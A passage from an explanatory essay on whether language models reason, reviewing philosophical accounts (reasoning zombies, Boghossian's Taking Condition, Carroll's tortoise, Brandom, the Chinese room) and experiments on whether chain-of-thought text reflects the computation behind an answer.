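| Measure of the text | Correlation with hit rate, calculated from the paper's figures for each model |
|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | about 0 |
| Grammatical complexity | 0.26 |
| Share of technical terms | 0.58 |

With 23 models, a correlation of 0.58 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But it may not reflect fluency, since the terms came from CrossConnect's own context and output about the actual system would naturally contain more of them. In a sample this small, a correlation of 0 is also compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about -0.4 to 0.4.

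None of the three measures captures what readers mean by polish, since a plain, well-written list of risks could score low on all of them. And if all 23 models write competently, as models of 2025 generally do, their fluency differs too little to predict much. This weakens the study as a test of correlation but supports the sceptics' first claim, because readers can't use a quality that every model has to tell good analyses from bad ones.

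The study is also limited to one system, in Japanese, and one expert did all the scoring. The expert rescored a tenth of the scenarios three months later, and 98.8% of the hit ratings agreed, but this shows only that the expert was consistent. The hit rate also doesn't count a real risk as a hit if it never happened to cause an incident.

Morozumi and Hayashi also attribute the differences between models to their "reasoning patterns", but the evidence for this is weaker. They had no reasoning logs for 15 of the 23 models, so they inferred the pattern from the quality of the scenarios it was meant to explain. They acknowledge that this is circular. Their judgements are also debatable. For example, they praise a scenario about malware on the developer's home computer for its attention to context, but criticise one about the developer's unencrypted home Wi-Fi as generic.

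### Predicting the next word

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) say outright, in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, that the way a model combines the text in front of it "lacks any genuine reasoning". They also warn of *epistemia*, their word for a condition in which plausible wording takes the place of evaluating a claim, so that users feel they know something without having judged it. They think this happens even when the answer is correct. This warning requires only that fluency be weak evidence of reasoning, not that models lack reasoning altogether.

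They base this partly on a mathematical description of how models write. They picture a graph whose points are tokens and whose links carry probabilities, with the model moving at random from one token to the next. They say an apparent conclusion is only the place where this random walk stops.

The trouble is that this describes every source of text. For a text made up of the words w₁ to wₙ, the chain rule of probability gives

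P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

whoever or whatever produces the words. When an accountant working aloud reaches "so the total comes to", her next word has a probability too, and it is close to 1 for the right figure because she has done the sum. The description is true of her and she is still reasoning. To find out whether a model is reasoning, one has to ask how it arrives at the probabilities.

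Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, add that the picture of a graph misleadingly suggests fixed links between words. A model computes each probability afresh from all the preceding text. No model could store links for every possible text, for much the same reason that Shieber's memorising machine runs out of stored replies.

A more general reply is that a training goal doesn't determine which process a system learns to meet it. Natural selection favours only successful reproduction, yet it produced people who can do geometry. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has given the example of a detective novel whose last page names the culprit. Following the clues would help a model predict that name accurately. Developers also train reasoning models on whether their answers are correct, so predicting human text is no longer the only goal.

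This reply shows that prediction could produce reasoning, but not that it has. A model will also learn simpler methods that work on its training text. Mahowald and colleagues mention models that seemed able to tell when one sentence followed from another but actually relied on words the two shared. When researchers removed that clue, the models' scores could fall to chance. Similarly, one could predict the culprit in many detective novels by picking the least likely suspect, without reasoning from the evidence.

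Quattrociocchi and colleagues also compare human and machine judgement at seven stages (grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causality, metacognition and value) and find a "fault line" at each. For instance, a person who hears "say that again and see what happens" recognises a threat from the voice and face, while a model may have only a transcript. Cabitza and Colombo accept the warning about fluency but think the comparison is unfair, because it considers people together with their bodies, colleagues, institutions and the consequences they face, but considers the model without its users or the organisation that deploys it. People, too, often reason from correlations and rationalise, and they rely on written records and other people's criticism to catch their mistakes.

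Several of the fault lines also have little to do with reasoning. An accountant can work out a tax bill without caring about it, and a loan officer can assess an application without seeing or hearing the applicant. Causality is more relevant to reasoning. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that models track which words go together and so do badly on unfamiliar questions about cause and effect, and experiments can test this claim.

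In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi describes an experiment in which 50 people and six models rated the credibility of news sources and justified their ratings. The ratings were often similar, but the people's justifications drew on outside facts, past events and experience, while the models' reflected patterns in language. He takes this as evidence that the models reached their ratings differently. He may be right, but he is inferring the process behind a justification from its wording, and the idea of epistemia is supposed to be a warning against that inference. Presumably he would not have been persuaded that a model was reasoning if its justifications had mentioned more outside facts.

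*Beyond Hallucinations* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument by comparing models to human intuition, which is fast and associative. It argues that models lack the slower thinking that checks and corrects intuition. This account fits the model that answered "sugar cube" and defended it, but it is a weaker fit for the reasoning model that considered a pencil and a candle and then rejected them, unless that rejection was itself only a familiar pattern of words.

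### Indifference to truth

In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT is designed to produce text that looks as if a person wrote it, and that the text is true only by accident. They used "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, in which a bullshitter, unlike a liar trying to hide the truth, doesn't care whether what he says is true. They thought it misleading to call a model's false statements "hallucinations", because the word suggests that the model normally perceives the world correctly and sometimes misperceives it.

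An obvious objection is that only something capable of caring can be indifferent. A broken thermometer gives false readings, but nobody would call it indifferent to the temperature. Hicks and his colleagues anticipated this objection and distinguished two kinds of bullshit. *Hard* bullshit involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, and they left open whether ChatGPT has such intentions. *Soft* bullshit requires only a lack of concern for the truth, so a system with no concerns at all meets the definition. This answers the objection, but the definition then covers any mindless system that produces sentences, including one that makes automatic announcements at a railway station, even though those announcements are usually true.

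A better question is whether truth influences what the model writes. Training that rewards verifiably correct answers makes a model's output depend on correctness to some degree, at least in mathematics and programming. Nothing comparable checks whether the reasons in a loan letter are the lender's real ones, so the argument that fluency shows only skill with language is more convincing there.

Someone can be indifferent to the truth and still reason well. The loan officer who disliked an address didn't care whether his letter was honest, but he had to think carefully to write it. If Hicks and his colleagues are right, readers shouldn't take a model's assertions on trust. But that wouldn't settle whether the model reasons its way to plausible text or produces it by some simpler method.

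### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati's hypothesis is that even a reasoning model mostly does "approximate retrieval" from its training text. He told Quanta Magazine that the chain of thought is like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. On this view, the words needn't describe any steps, because they only have to make a good answer more likely. He finds it implausible that a model would write a true step-by-step account before the solution, because for a system trained as these are, that would be harder than guessing the solution.

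His published position is more cautious. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) don't deny that writing intermediate tokens improves the answers, and say their argument isn't about whether a model reasons as people do. They deny that the text leads to the solution in a way a reader could follow as logic. Their evidence includes experiments in which researchers altered the traces. The paper therefore mainly argues that the text is poor evidence of reasoning, whereas approximate retrieval is a hypothesis about what happens instead.

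Kambhampati and colleagues give the example of an "aha" that DeepSeek reported in R1's steps as a sign of sudden insight. A person who says "aha" has usually just changed her mind about something. When a model writes it, they point out, the only change for the next round of computation is one extra token in the text. But this doesn't show that the word reflected no insight. Something in the computation made "aha" probable at that point. It could have been a mistake in the previous line or just the fact that people tend to write "aha" at about that stage of a solution, and the word would look the same either way.

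The hypothesis is also imprecise, because "approximate" can cover many kinds of retrieval. If a model retrieves a solution to a similar problem, identifies the steps that no longer apply and replaces them correctly, many people would call that reasoning by analogy. Kempt and Lavie would too, since they count imitation that tests and revises itself as reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues also describe reward training as a way of building some of the checker's work into the model, so what it retrieves has at least been filtered for correctness.

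A system that relies on retrieving examples should nevertheless get much worse once a problem needs more steps than its examples had. A person who has learnt long multiplication can apply the same method to longer numbers than she has ever seen, though with more slips. Kambhampati calls the system's limit the "inference horizon" and thinks that Apple researchers found it in 2025, when the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on longer versions of simple puzzles. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replies that the collapse came from a quirk in how developers trained those models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have it. Kambhampati answers that newer models have only moved the horizon further out. To settle this, researchers would have to test whether a model's errors increase gradually as problems get longer, as a person's do, or jump suddenly at a certain length.

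## The case that reasoning lies in the process or in the reasoner, not in the text

Bubeck and Kambhampati both judge models largely by how well they solve problems. Other writers think that good solutions, like good prose, can't settle whether reasoning has taken place, because that depends on how the conclusion came about or on who drew it. Some computer scientists therefore look for the right kind of mechanism, while some philosophers look for a reasoner, someone who takes the premises to support the conclusion and whom others can hold to what she says.

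### Rules applied exactly

Lawrence and Maasch (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, complain that researchers often announce that a model reasons without saying what they mean, which makes the claim impossible to check. They propose a definition. At each step t, a reasoner is in a state

Sₜ = ⟨Bₜ, Eₜ, Rₜ⟩

where B stands for its current beliefs, E for the evidence it has received from outside, and R for its rules. Each new belief results from applying a rule to the previous beliefs and the current evidence:

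Bₜ = r(Bₜ₋₁, Eₜ), for some rule r in Rₜ₋₁

A "belief" here is the output of an earlier step, or something the system started with. The definition doesn't require understanding or consciousness. It also allows meta rules, which revise the other rules.

Suppose a lender's system starts with three premises: the applicant's debt payments exceed 40% of her income; if payments exceed 40% of income, the application fails the affordability check; and if an application fails the check, the lender refuses it. The system's only rule is modus ponens, which derives "Y" from "X" and "if X then Y".

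| Step | What the rule is applied to | Beliefs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | None |
| 1 | "Payments exceed 40%" and "if payments exceed 40%, the application fails" | The application fails |
| 2 | "The application fails" and "if it fails, the lender refuses" | The application fails; the lender refuses |

A step is *valid* if it results from applying one of the system's rules to its current state. It is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. If somebody had mistyped the applicant's income, both steps above would be valid but unsound.

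Under this definition, choosing which rule to apply is not part of reasoning, so a process that picks its rules at random can still be valid. Writing down the steps is not part of reasoning either. A reasoner may have a "trace writer", which records each step from the states and rules involved, but the steps happen with or without it. A language model's chain of thought is not guaranteed to record the steps in this way, and Lawrence and Maasch call it a "mode of expression".

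Their account fits the case of the loan officer who disliked an address. If his rule was to refuse everyone from that street, and he applied it, he reasoned validly from a bad rule. His letter gives a different valid argument, based on the 40% limit, but that argument played no part in his decision.

### Reasoning zombies

Lawrence and Maasch use the term *reasoning zombie* for a system that talks like a reasoner but lacks a valid mechanism for reaching its conclusions. It might be guessing or repeating something it has memorised. The name comes from philosophy's zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but experiences nothing. A perfect reasoning zombie, which would match a true reasoner in every circumstance, is also imaginary. Lawrence and Maasch think that imperfect ones already exist and that experiments can often distinguish them from true reasoners. They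 don't try to settle whether today's reasoning models are among them.

Rebecca Lowe uses a similar phrase for a different idea in *Why we should be talking about zombie reasoning* (The Pursuit of Liberalism). She holds that reasoning requires an inner life, so anything an AI does is only "zombie reasoning", however it works inside. One of her readers objects, much as Turing did to his critics, that by this standard nobody could tell whether other people reason either. Lawrence and Maasch avoid this problem because their zombie lacks a mechanism, which an engineer could in principle look for.

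The difficulty with their definition is that very little fails it. They themselves count a simple program that predicts each word from the one before it. The program estimates the probability of a next word as

P(next word | previous word) = C(previous word, next word) / C(previous word)

where C counts how often a word or a pair of words occurs in the training text. If "is" occurs 1,000 times and "refused" comes straight after it 20 times, the probability of "refused" is 2%. The program always picks the likeliest word, and because it does so exactly, it reasons validly. So does a program that answers "4" to every question. Even Block's lookup machine would qualify, as a fixed program following fixed rules.

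Lawrence and Maasch accept this. They say that fitting the formal definition is "not necessarily meaningful in itself", and in their checklist for researchers they ask for a useful process that goes beyond a model's ordinary operation. In effect, a system is a zombie only relative to the rules it is supposed to follow. A language model applies its own arithmetic exactly every time it computes a probability, but that doesn't establish whether it also applies the lender's 40% rule, which is what the applicant cares about.

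This is a practical advantage, because anyone who asks whether a system reasoned about a loan has to say first which rule should have governed the decision, and can then investigate whether it did. But the definition leaves open which rules matter, and much of the dispute over whether models "really" reason is about that question.

### Whether people would pass

Validity requires a system to execute each rule "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes". That seems to rule out most human reasoning, because accountants sometimes drop digits and jurors weighing two witnesses follow no rule they could write down.

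Lawrence and Maasch can reply that they make no claims about natural intelligence. That reply is somewhat weak, because they model their definition partly on the philosopher John Broome's account of how people reason. If the standard applies only to machines, it is also open to Turing's complaint about double standards.

Lawrence and Maasch's better answer is that exactness concerns how a system carries out a rule, whatever the rule says. A rule can deal in probabilities, as Bayes' rule does, or tell the reasoner to approximate. It can also allow for exceptions, so that someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, then withdraws the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Nobody has to write the rules by hand, either. Lawrence and Maasch titled the 2026 version of their paper *Reasoning is a Learnable Rule-Based Process*, and they reject the idea that one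 must choose between rules and systems that learn from data. On their account, two people with conflicting moral principles can both reason validly if each applies her own.

This covers rules of thumb and much everyday judgement, perhaps even the jury's if the jurors have learnt rules they can't state, but it doesn't cover slips. When an accountant forgets to carry a one, either she failed to apply the rule for addition, in which case that step wasn't reasoning, or she correctly applied an odder rule that omits the carry in this one place. If we allow the second description, nobody could ever make a mistake. Saul Kripke raised a related problem in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, arguing that nothing in a person's past behaviour determines which of many possible rules she has been following.

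We would naturally say that a person who makes a mistake in a sum was still adding. If a reasoner can apply a rule imperfectly, then it is hard to see why a model that applies the same rule correctly 99 times in 100 should not count as reasoning because of the one error. Exactness still matters in practice, because a system that gets each step right 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). People cope with this by checking their work, so a reasoner probably needs either exact steps or a way to catch mistakes.

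The computer scientist Leslie Valiant's theory of Robust Logic offers a looser kind of rule that suits people better. *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026) illustrates it with the question of whether Aristotle owned a coffee machine. Most people can answer, and recently most language models can too, without having studied what Aristotle owned. Presumably they combine what they know about when Aristotle lived with what they know about when coffee machines appeared. On this theory, reasoning means chaining together separately learned rules. Each step uses a rule to update an imagined scene, and the chain is sound as long as the rules still hold as the scene changes. *The Parameters of Educability* (2024) adds that nobody has a satisfactory definition of human reasoning. It treats different kinds of reasoning, such as working out other people's motives, as different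 rules applied by the same chaining mechanism.

Some engineers would say that how a system reaches its answers doesn't matter if the answers are good enough. Lawrence and Maasch partly agree, writing "Sometimes yes, sometimes no". A zombie may do well where mistakes do little harm. But any set of test questions is finite, and a method that gets those questions right for the wrong reason can fail when circumstances change, a rare case turns up, or somebody tries to fool it. Lawrence and Maasch think medicine and policing need valid processes. Lending could plausibly be added to their list.

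### Transformers as Markov kernels

Højer is less willing to leave the question open and argues that models do "inference" instead of reasoning. His argument rests on a mathematical description of the transformer networks behind most models. In a *Markov process*, the next state depends only on the present state and not on how the process got there. A model has a finite vocabulary and can take in only so many tokens at once, so one can describe it as a *Markov kernel*, a fixed function κ that assigns to each possible context x a set of probabilities for the next token.

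Højer then asks what it would take for such a function to behave logically. It would have to meet two conditions:

distance( κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x)) ) ≤ ε, for every change t to the context that preserves its logic

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ, whenever y follows from x by a given rule

The first limits how far the probabilities may shift when the premises are reworded or reordered. The second requires a high probability for whatever the premises imply. A perfectly logical system would have ε and δ both equal to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.97 when the lender's rule comes before the applicant's figures and 0.90 when it comes after them, with "approve" taking up the rest. Then ε is at least 0.07 and δ at least 0.10. Højer argues that training never enforces either condition. A model that comes close to meeting them has picked up regularities in its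 data, and nothing guarantees that it will stay close on the next question.

The argument depends little on the Markov description, since one can also describe a theorem-proving program with a limited memory as a Markov kernel in which every probability is 0 or 1. Lawrence and Maasch expressly allow for reasoning in which the present state contains everything required for the next step. The argument depends instead on the missing guarantee, and people don't have that guarantee either. Højer cites Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on the principle that a rational choice shouldn't depend on wording, but in 1981 they showed how badly people violate it. They described a disease expected to kill 600 people, and 72% of respondents preferred a programme that would save 200 of them for certain to a gamble with the same average outcome. When they told another group that 400 would die under the same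 programme, only 22% preferred it. If these answers show that the respondents weren't reasoning, then by the same standard few people reason for long.

It is also unclear what would change Højer's mind. He suggests measuring ε and δ, which seems a good idea, but says the results would show only how stable the kernel is. If so, even a model that scored zero on both would be doing mere inference, and the disagreement would be about vocabulary. Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* defines reasoning as drawing conclusions "by generating inferences from observations", which is broad enough to cover most of what Højer describes. But he means "inference" in the statistician's sense of predicting from data, and he has a fair complaint that the word "reasoning" suggests more than that.

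### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

One thought can lead to another because of its content without any inference between them. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, imagines a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. He isn't treating his fun as a reason to believe in the suffering. Someone else remembers that it rained last night, knows that rain makes the streets wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. According to Boghossian, the difference is that she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws it because of that. Philosophers call this the *Taking Condition*.

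The depressive is a problem for Lawrence and Maasch's definition. He always follows the rule "After a thought about fun, think about suffering", so by their definition he reasons validly. The comparison with a language model is also worrying, because the words "46% of income" might make "refuse" probable in the same way that a thought about fun makes him think of suffering.

Boghossian excludes machines altogether from the kind of inference that matters in the theory of knowledge. In such inference, he says, the thinker makes the premises her reason for the conclusion, one can assess that reason as good or bad, and she is responsible for having reasoned well or badly. One can also assess digestion as good or bad, but nobody is to blame for digesting badly, because it isn't under a person's control. He excludes machine inferences because people hold at most a machine's designers, builders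 or users responsible for them. He also excludes the unconscious computations of the human visual system.

This is partly a stipulation, as Boghossian makes clear. He is specifying the notion of inference that interests him, and he allows that a thinner notion, in which one state leads to another because of its content, may well fit animals and machines. On his notion, the probability that a model reasoned is zero before anyone reads its output. Prior odds of zero stay at zero whatever the likelihood ratio, so no text or experiment could be evidence of reasoning by a machine. Someone who wants to know whether a model's answer rested on its stated reasons can set responsibility aside and ask whether the model took those reasons to support the answer and gave the answer because of that.

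Taking premises to support a conclusion is hard to identify even in people. Most everyday inferences are quick, and people make them without consciously thinking "these premises support this conclusion." Boghossian answers that the taking is tacit. But Wright (2012) would drop the taking condition, which requires a reasoner to take the premises to support the conclusion. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition can't plausibly explain all the knowledge that people ordinarily gain by inference. If a taking can be tacit, it is also less obvious that a machine couldn't have one.

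One sign of reasoning would be that the thinker gives up the conclusion when the support for it disappears. Hilary Kornblith, whose view Boghossian rejects, uses animals to make a similar contrast. A frog will suck up a metal pellet rolled in front of it as if it were a fly, then do the same with the next one. A piping plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but stops doing this for a particular animal it has learned is harmless. Kornblith counts the plover as reasoning. Boghossian doesn't, because he doubts that the bird could have chosen to do otherwise. The contrast is still useful, because resubmitting the loan application at 35% would help show whether a model is more like the frog or the plover.

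### The tortoise's notebook

The best-known objection to the Taking Condition goes back to a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*, the tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are things that are equal to the same.

The tortoise accepts the premises (A) and (B) but not the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other, and challenges Achilles to force it to. Achilles asks it to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise grants C and still doesn't accept Z. So Achilles adds (D), that if A and B and C are true, Z must be true, and then (E). Months later he is still adding steps, and the tortoise says there are several million to go.

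Suppose that taking premises A and B to support a conclusion means having a further belief, C, that if A and B are true, so is the conclusion. If the thinker then needs to infer the conclusion from A, B and C, she must take those three to support it, which requires another belief, D. Each added belief requires another, without end, so inference becomes impossible.

The usual reply is that a rule of inference isn't another premise. Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* explains that a system of logic needs rules for deducing consequences as well as axioms. In Lawrence and Maasch's notation, modus ponens belongs in R, but the tortoise keeps getting Achilles to copy it into the evidence, where it does nothing until some rule acts on it. In 1958 the philosopher Peter Winch argued more broadly that learning to infer is learning to *do* something, and that no list of further rules can sum up how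 to apply a rule.

Boghossian's own reply is that, in her most basic takings, a thinker simply has a vivid impression that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, without inferring it. She can also act on these takings without another inference. A tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left doesn't deduce, as the ball arrives, that he should now hit one. His intention controls the stroke directly.

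Both replies stop the regress by making the last step something that happens rather than something the thinker believes. That makes it harder to deny that machines reason, because a program that applies modus ponens also moves directly from premises to conclusion without consulting a further premise. Boghossian would say that the program lacks the impression and the control. If he is right, those are real differences, but Carroll's dialogue doesn't support either one.

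The dialogue bears on what a reader can learn from text because everything Achilles writes down is correct, yet writing more never gets the tortoise to accept the conclusion. A chain of thought can likewise contain "therefore", "which means that" and an explicit statement of the rule, but these only add more lines, as in Achilles's notebook. Whether the premises led to the conclusion depends on a step that cannot itself be a line of text, even if a line describes it accurately.

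### Whether a model asserts anything

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom treats the reasoner's role as public. He describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which the players keep score of each other's commitments. Someone who asserts that a customer can't afford a loan commits herself to that claim and to whatever follows from it, for instance that the customer can't afford a larger loan on the same terms. She also gives others permission to repeat the claim on her authority, and if someone challenges it, she has to defend it or take it back.

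Brandom contrasts this with a parrot trained to say "that's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as any person, but it has no grasp of the concept, because it can't treat "that's red" as a reason for "that's coloured" or as ruling out "that's green". A language model is much better than the parrot at producing what follows from a sentence and what conflicts with it, and it can defend or withdraw a sentence when a user challenges it. If these abilities were enough to make something a participant in giving and asking for reasons, language models would qualify.

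Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that chatbots don't assert anything. A chatbot has no communicative intentions, he says, so it can't distinguish between asserting something and merely suggesting it, and its expressions of confidence or doubt are set independently of what it claims. This last claim can be tested empirically. If a model writes "perhaps" more often when it turns out to be wrong, the word carries information, whether or not there is an intention behind it. Magnus also mentions Fintan Mallory, who thinks that people who treat a chatbot's output as meaningful assertion are engaged in make-believe, and Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, who call such output "quasi-testimony".

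An example from Magnus shows what chatbots lack on Brandom's account. He asked an early version of ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, and it replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A lecturer who said this would have contradicted herself, and she would have to stop saying it once a student pointed that out. A chatbot may apologise and correct the names just as readily, but its retraction binds nobody. Unless the program supplies the record of that exchange, the next user starts from the same place and may get the same three philosophers.

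This may change. Brandom's commitments are statuses that players grant one another, so his account doesn't depend on what a player is made of. If a system remembered its claims and people held it to them, it would be a stronger candidate. For now, it seems more accurate to say that a model produces sentences that someone else may then assert. With a letter template, the lender makes the assertion only by sending the letter. Whether the lender can defend it is a question about responsibility for the decision.

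### The Chinese room

John Searle's thought experiment in his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* separates these views more sharply than any language model does. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in more Chinese writing. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it specifies, and passes them back. He doesn't know that the people outside have sent him a story and some questions about it. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

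Searle was responding to programs from the 1970s that answered questions about things a story left unsaid. In his example, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, so a good answer looks like the result of an inference.

On Lawrence and Maasch's definition the room reasons validly, since Searle applies the rules exactly and the definition doesn't require him to understand them. On Boghossian's definition Searle does make an inference, but it is about shapes instead of the story. He takes the arrival of one shape, together with the rulebook, to support copying out another. He doesn't take the burnt hamburger to support anything, because he doesn't know there is one. Brandom would presumably say that nobody in the room is committed to the claim that the man left his food, since Searle wouldn't know he had made the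 claim if somebody challenged it in English.

Stoljar and Zhang make much the same objection to language models in a 2024 argument that *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) examines. They argue that if a model had premises, these would always be about statistical patterns among tokens, which don't support conclusions about the world. Something that never responded correctly to its evidence would hardly count as a thinker. They concede that a model's conclusions might also be about tokens. The model would then be inferring correctly, but only about tokens, as Searle does in the room. Researchers can look inside a model to investigate whether its internal states are only about tokens.

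Many of Searle's critics replied that he is only a part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, work outdoors, and still understand nothing. That answer depends on our being able to imagine him doing this. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications per token, so a man doing one a second would take more than 6,000 years to produce a single token. What he understood along the way may not be a good guide to whether the system he was running understands. Still, the critics have shown only that the whole system might understand, and they need a further reason to think it does.

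Suppose the people outside send in a loan application, and the reply is a letter in fluent Chinese refusing the loan on the grounds that the payments are 46% and the limit is 40%. If asked why he refused the loan, Searle will truthfully say that he refused nobody and only copied shapes according to the rulebook. Even though nobody in the room has heard of the applicant, the letter gives the real reason for the refusal, not a rationalisation, if the rulebook's instructions amount to comparing the payments with the limit and would have produced an approval at 35%.

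## Whether written chains of thought show how an answer was reached

A refusal letter comes after the decision, but a reasoning model writes its chain of thought before the answer and computes the answer using the chain as part of its input. Suppose a model handling the loan application writes "payments are 46% of income, the limit is 40%, so the application fails", and then "refuse". Whether this text helped cause the refusal and whether its meaning describes what caused the refusal are separate questions that can have different answers.

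| | The text describes the cause | The text doesn't describe the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The text helps cause the answer | The model refuses because it has written that 46% is over the limit | The applicant's address makes the model write "the application fails", and those words then make it refuse |
| The text has no effect on the answer | The model has already compared the two figures and would refuse whatever it wrote | The address has already settled the answer, and the sentence about 46% changes nothing |

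Most experiments on chains of thought test only one of these questions, though people often cite the results as if they had tested both.

### What writing steps makes possible

The best general argument that the text helps is mathematical. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do many operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence before it produces the next token. Some problems seem to need a longer sequence. For example, suppose there are five cups in a row and a long list of instructions, each of which rearranges all five. The obvious way to find the cups' final order is to apply the instructions one at a time and keep track of where each cup is.

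Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained transformers on this kind of task and on two others that researchers believe need many steps in sequence. The models needed only a few layers when they wrote out steps, but otherwise they needed a very large number of layers or failed altogether. For comparison, the experiments included a kind of addition that transformers can do in parallel, which even a shallow model can do without written steps.

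*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the number of steps affects what a transformer can compute. The results assume some standard conjectures about computational complexity and a slightly idealised transformer.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems within a fairly small class called TC⁰, which suit parallel work |
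| About log n | Slightly more, but not whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| About n | Any problem that needs only a fixed number of internal states, such as tracking the cups |
| A power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of n |

So if a model reliably tracks the cups through a list far too long for its layers, it must have used the text for part of the computation. These results don't show that the words mean what they appear to mean. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, explains that the proofs typically use the written tokens to record the state of an imaginary computing machine and the contents of its memory tape. The mathematician can choose any code for this record, not just English. The proofs also concern what a transformer could do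 with ideal settings, which training might never find.

The theorems also don't help much with the loan example. Comparing 46% with 40% takes very few operations, so a model could do it without writing anything, and it could write a sentence about the comparison after it had already reached its answer.

### Dots in place of words

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, found two tasks where models still benefited when meaningless symbols replaced written steps. If the steps helped because of their content, the replacement should have removed the benefit. For the first task, they trained a very small model, with 34 million parameters and four layers, to say whether a list contained three items whose digits added up to a multiple of 10 in every position. The items 15, 22 and 73 qualify, because 1 + 2 + 7 and 5 + 2 + 3 both make 10. Models that had to answer immediately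 failed on the harder versions, even with five times as much training. Models that first produced a row of dots got every answer right. On the second task, dots brought accuracy to 94%.

Each dot gives the network another position at which to compute, even though dots can't describe anything. The network can add the first pair of items at one dot and a different pair at another, then combine the results at the end. This works only for calculations that don't depend on one another. Dots wouldn't help the model track cups through a long list, because even a very long row of them leaves a transformer within TC⁰.

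The model also needed special training to use the dots. Its other training examples had to show a solution made of independent parts. It didn't learn when Pfau and colleagues gave it examples in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they do in most human reasoning. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, did no better on ordinary questions with dots than without them.

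Some larger models now gain from filler text without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, open models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Placing filler such as dots or counting between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", DeepSeek V3 went from 54% to 72%. Scrambled filler helped less on those questions, by about 10 percentage points, so the choice of tokens made some difference even when they carried no message. When Brauer and colleagues stopped Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason, from reasoning in words, filler raised its accuracy on the equations from 31% to 46%.

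So when a model answers more accurately after writing more, the extra tokens helped, but their meaning may not have. But Brauer and colleagues also found a difference between dots and written steps. They estimated which numbers the network was representing internally at each point as it solved the equations. With dots, the intermediate values were spread across the row. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared inside the network just before the model wrote it. In this simple arithmetic, at least, the written numbers matched what the network was computing at the time.

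### Mazes with the wrong workings

Another way to test whether steps help because of their meaning is to train a model on steps that, unlike dots, have a clear meaning but belong to another problem. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) did this with mazes on a 30 by 30 grid, because a program can check every step, which nobody can reliably do for pages of rambling English.

The correct workings came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of squares it could explore next and always picks the one with the lowest value of

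f = g + h

where g is the distance from the start to that square, and h is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. The workings, or trace, record each square that the algorithm adds to the list or finishes with. Valmeekam and colleagues trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned from correct traces. Others learned from swapped ones, in which each maze came with the right route but the trace from some other maze.

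| Training examples contained | Loop-free mazes | Mazes with loops | Cave-like mazes (a new kind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The route only | 10.0% | not reported | not reported |
| The correct trace, then the route | 79.9% | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Another maze's trace, then the route | 83.3% | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The figures are the percentage of mazes for which each model found a valid route. The models in the first column trained on mazes without loops, and those in the other two on mazes with loops. None of the models trained on swapped traces produced a valid trace for the maze it was given. They still did at least as well in these tests as the models trained on correct traces, and far better than the model trained on routes alone.

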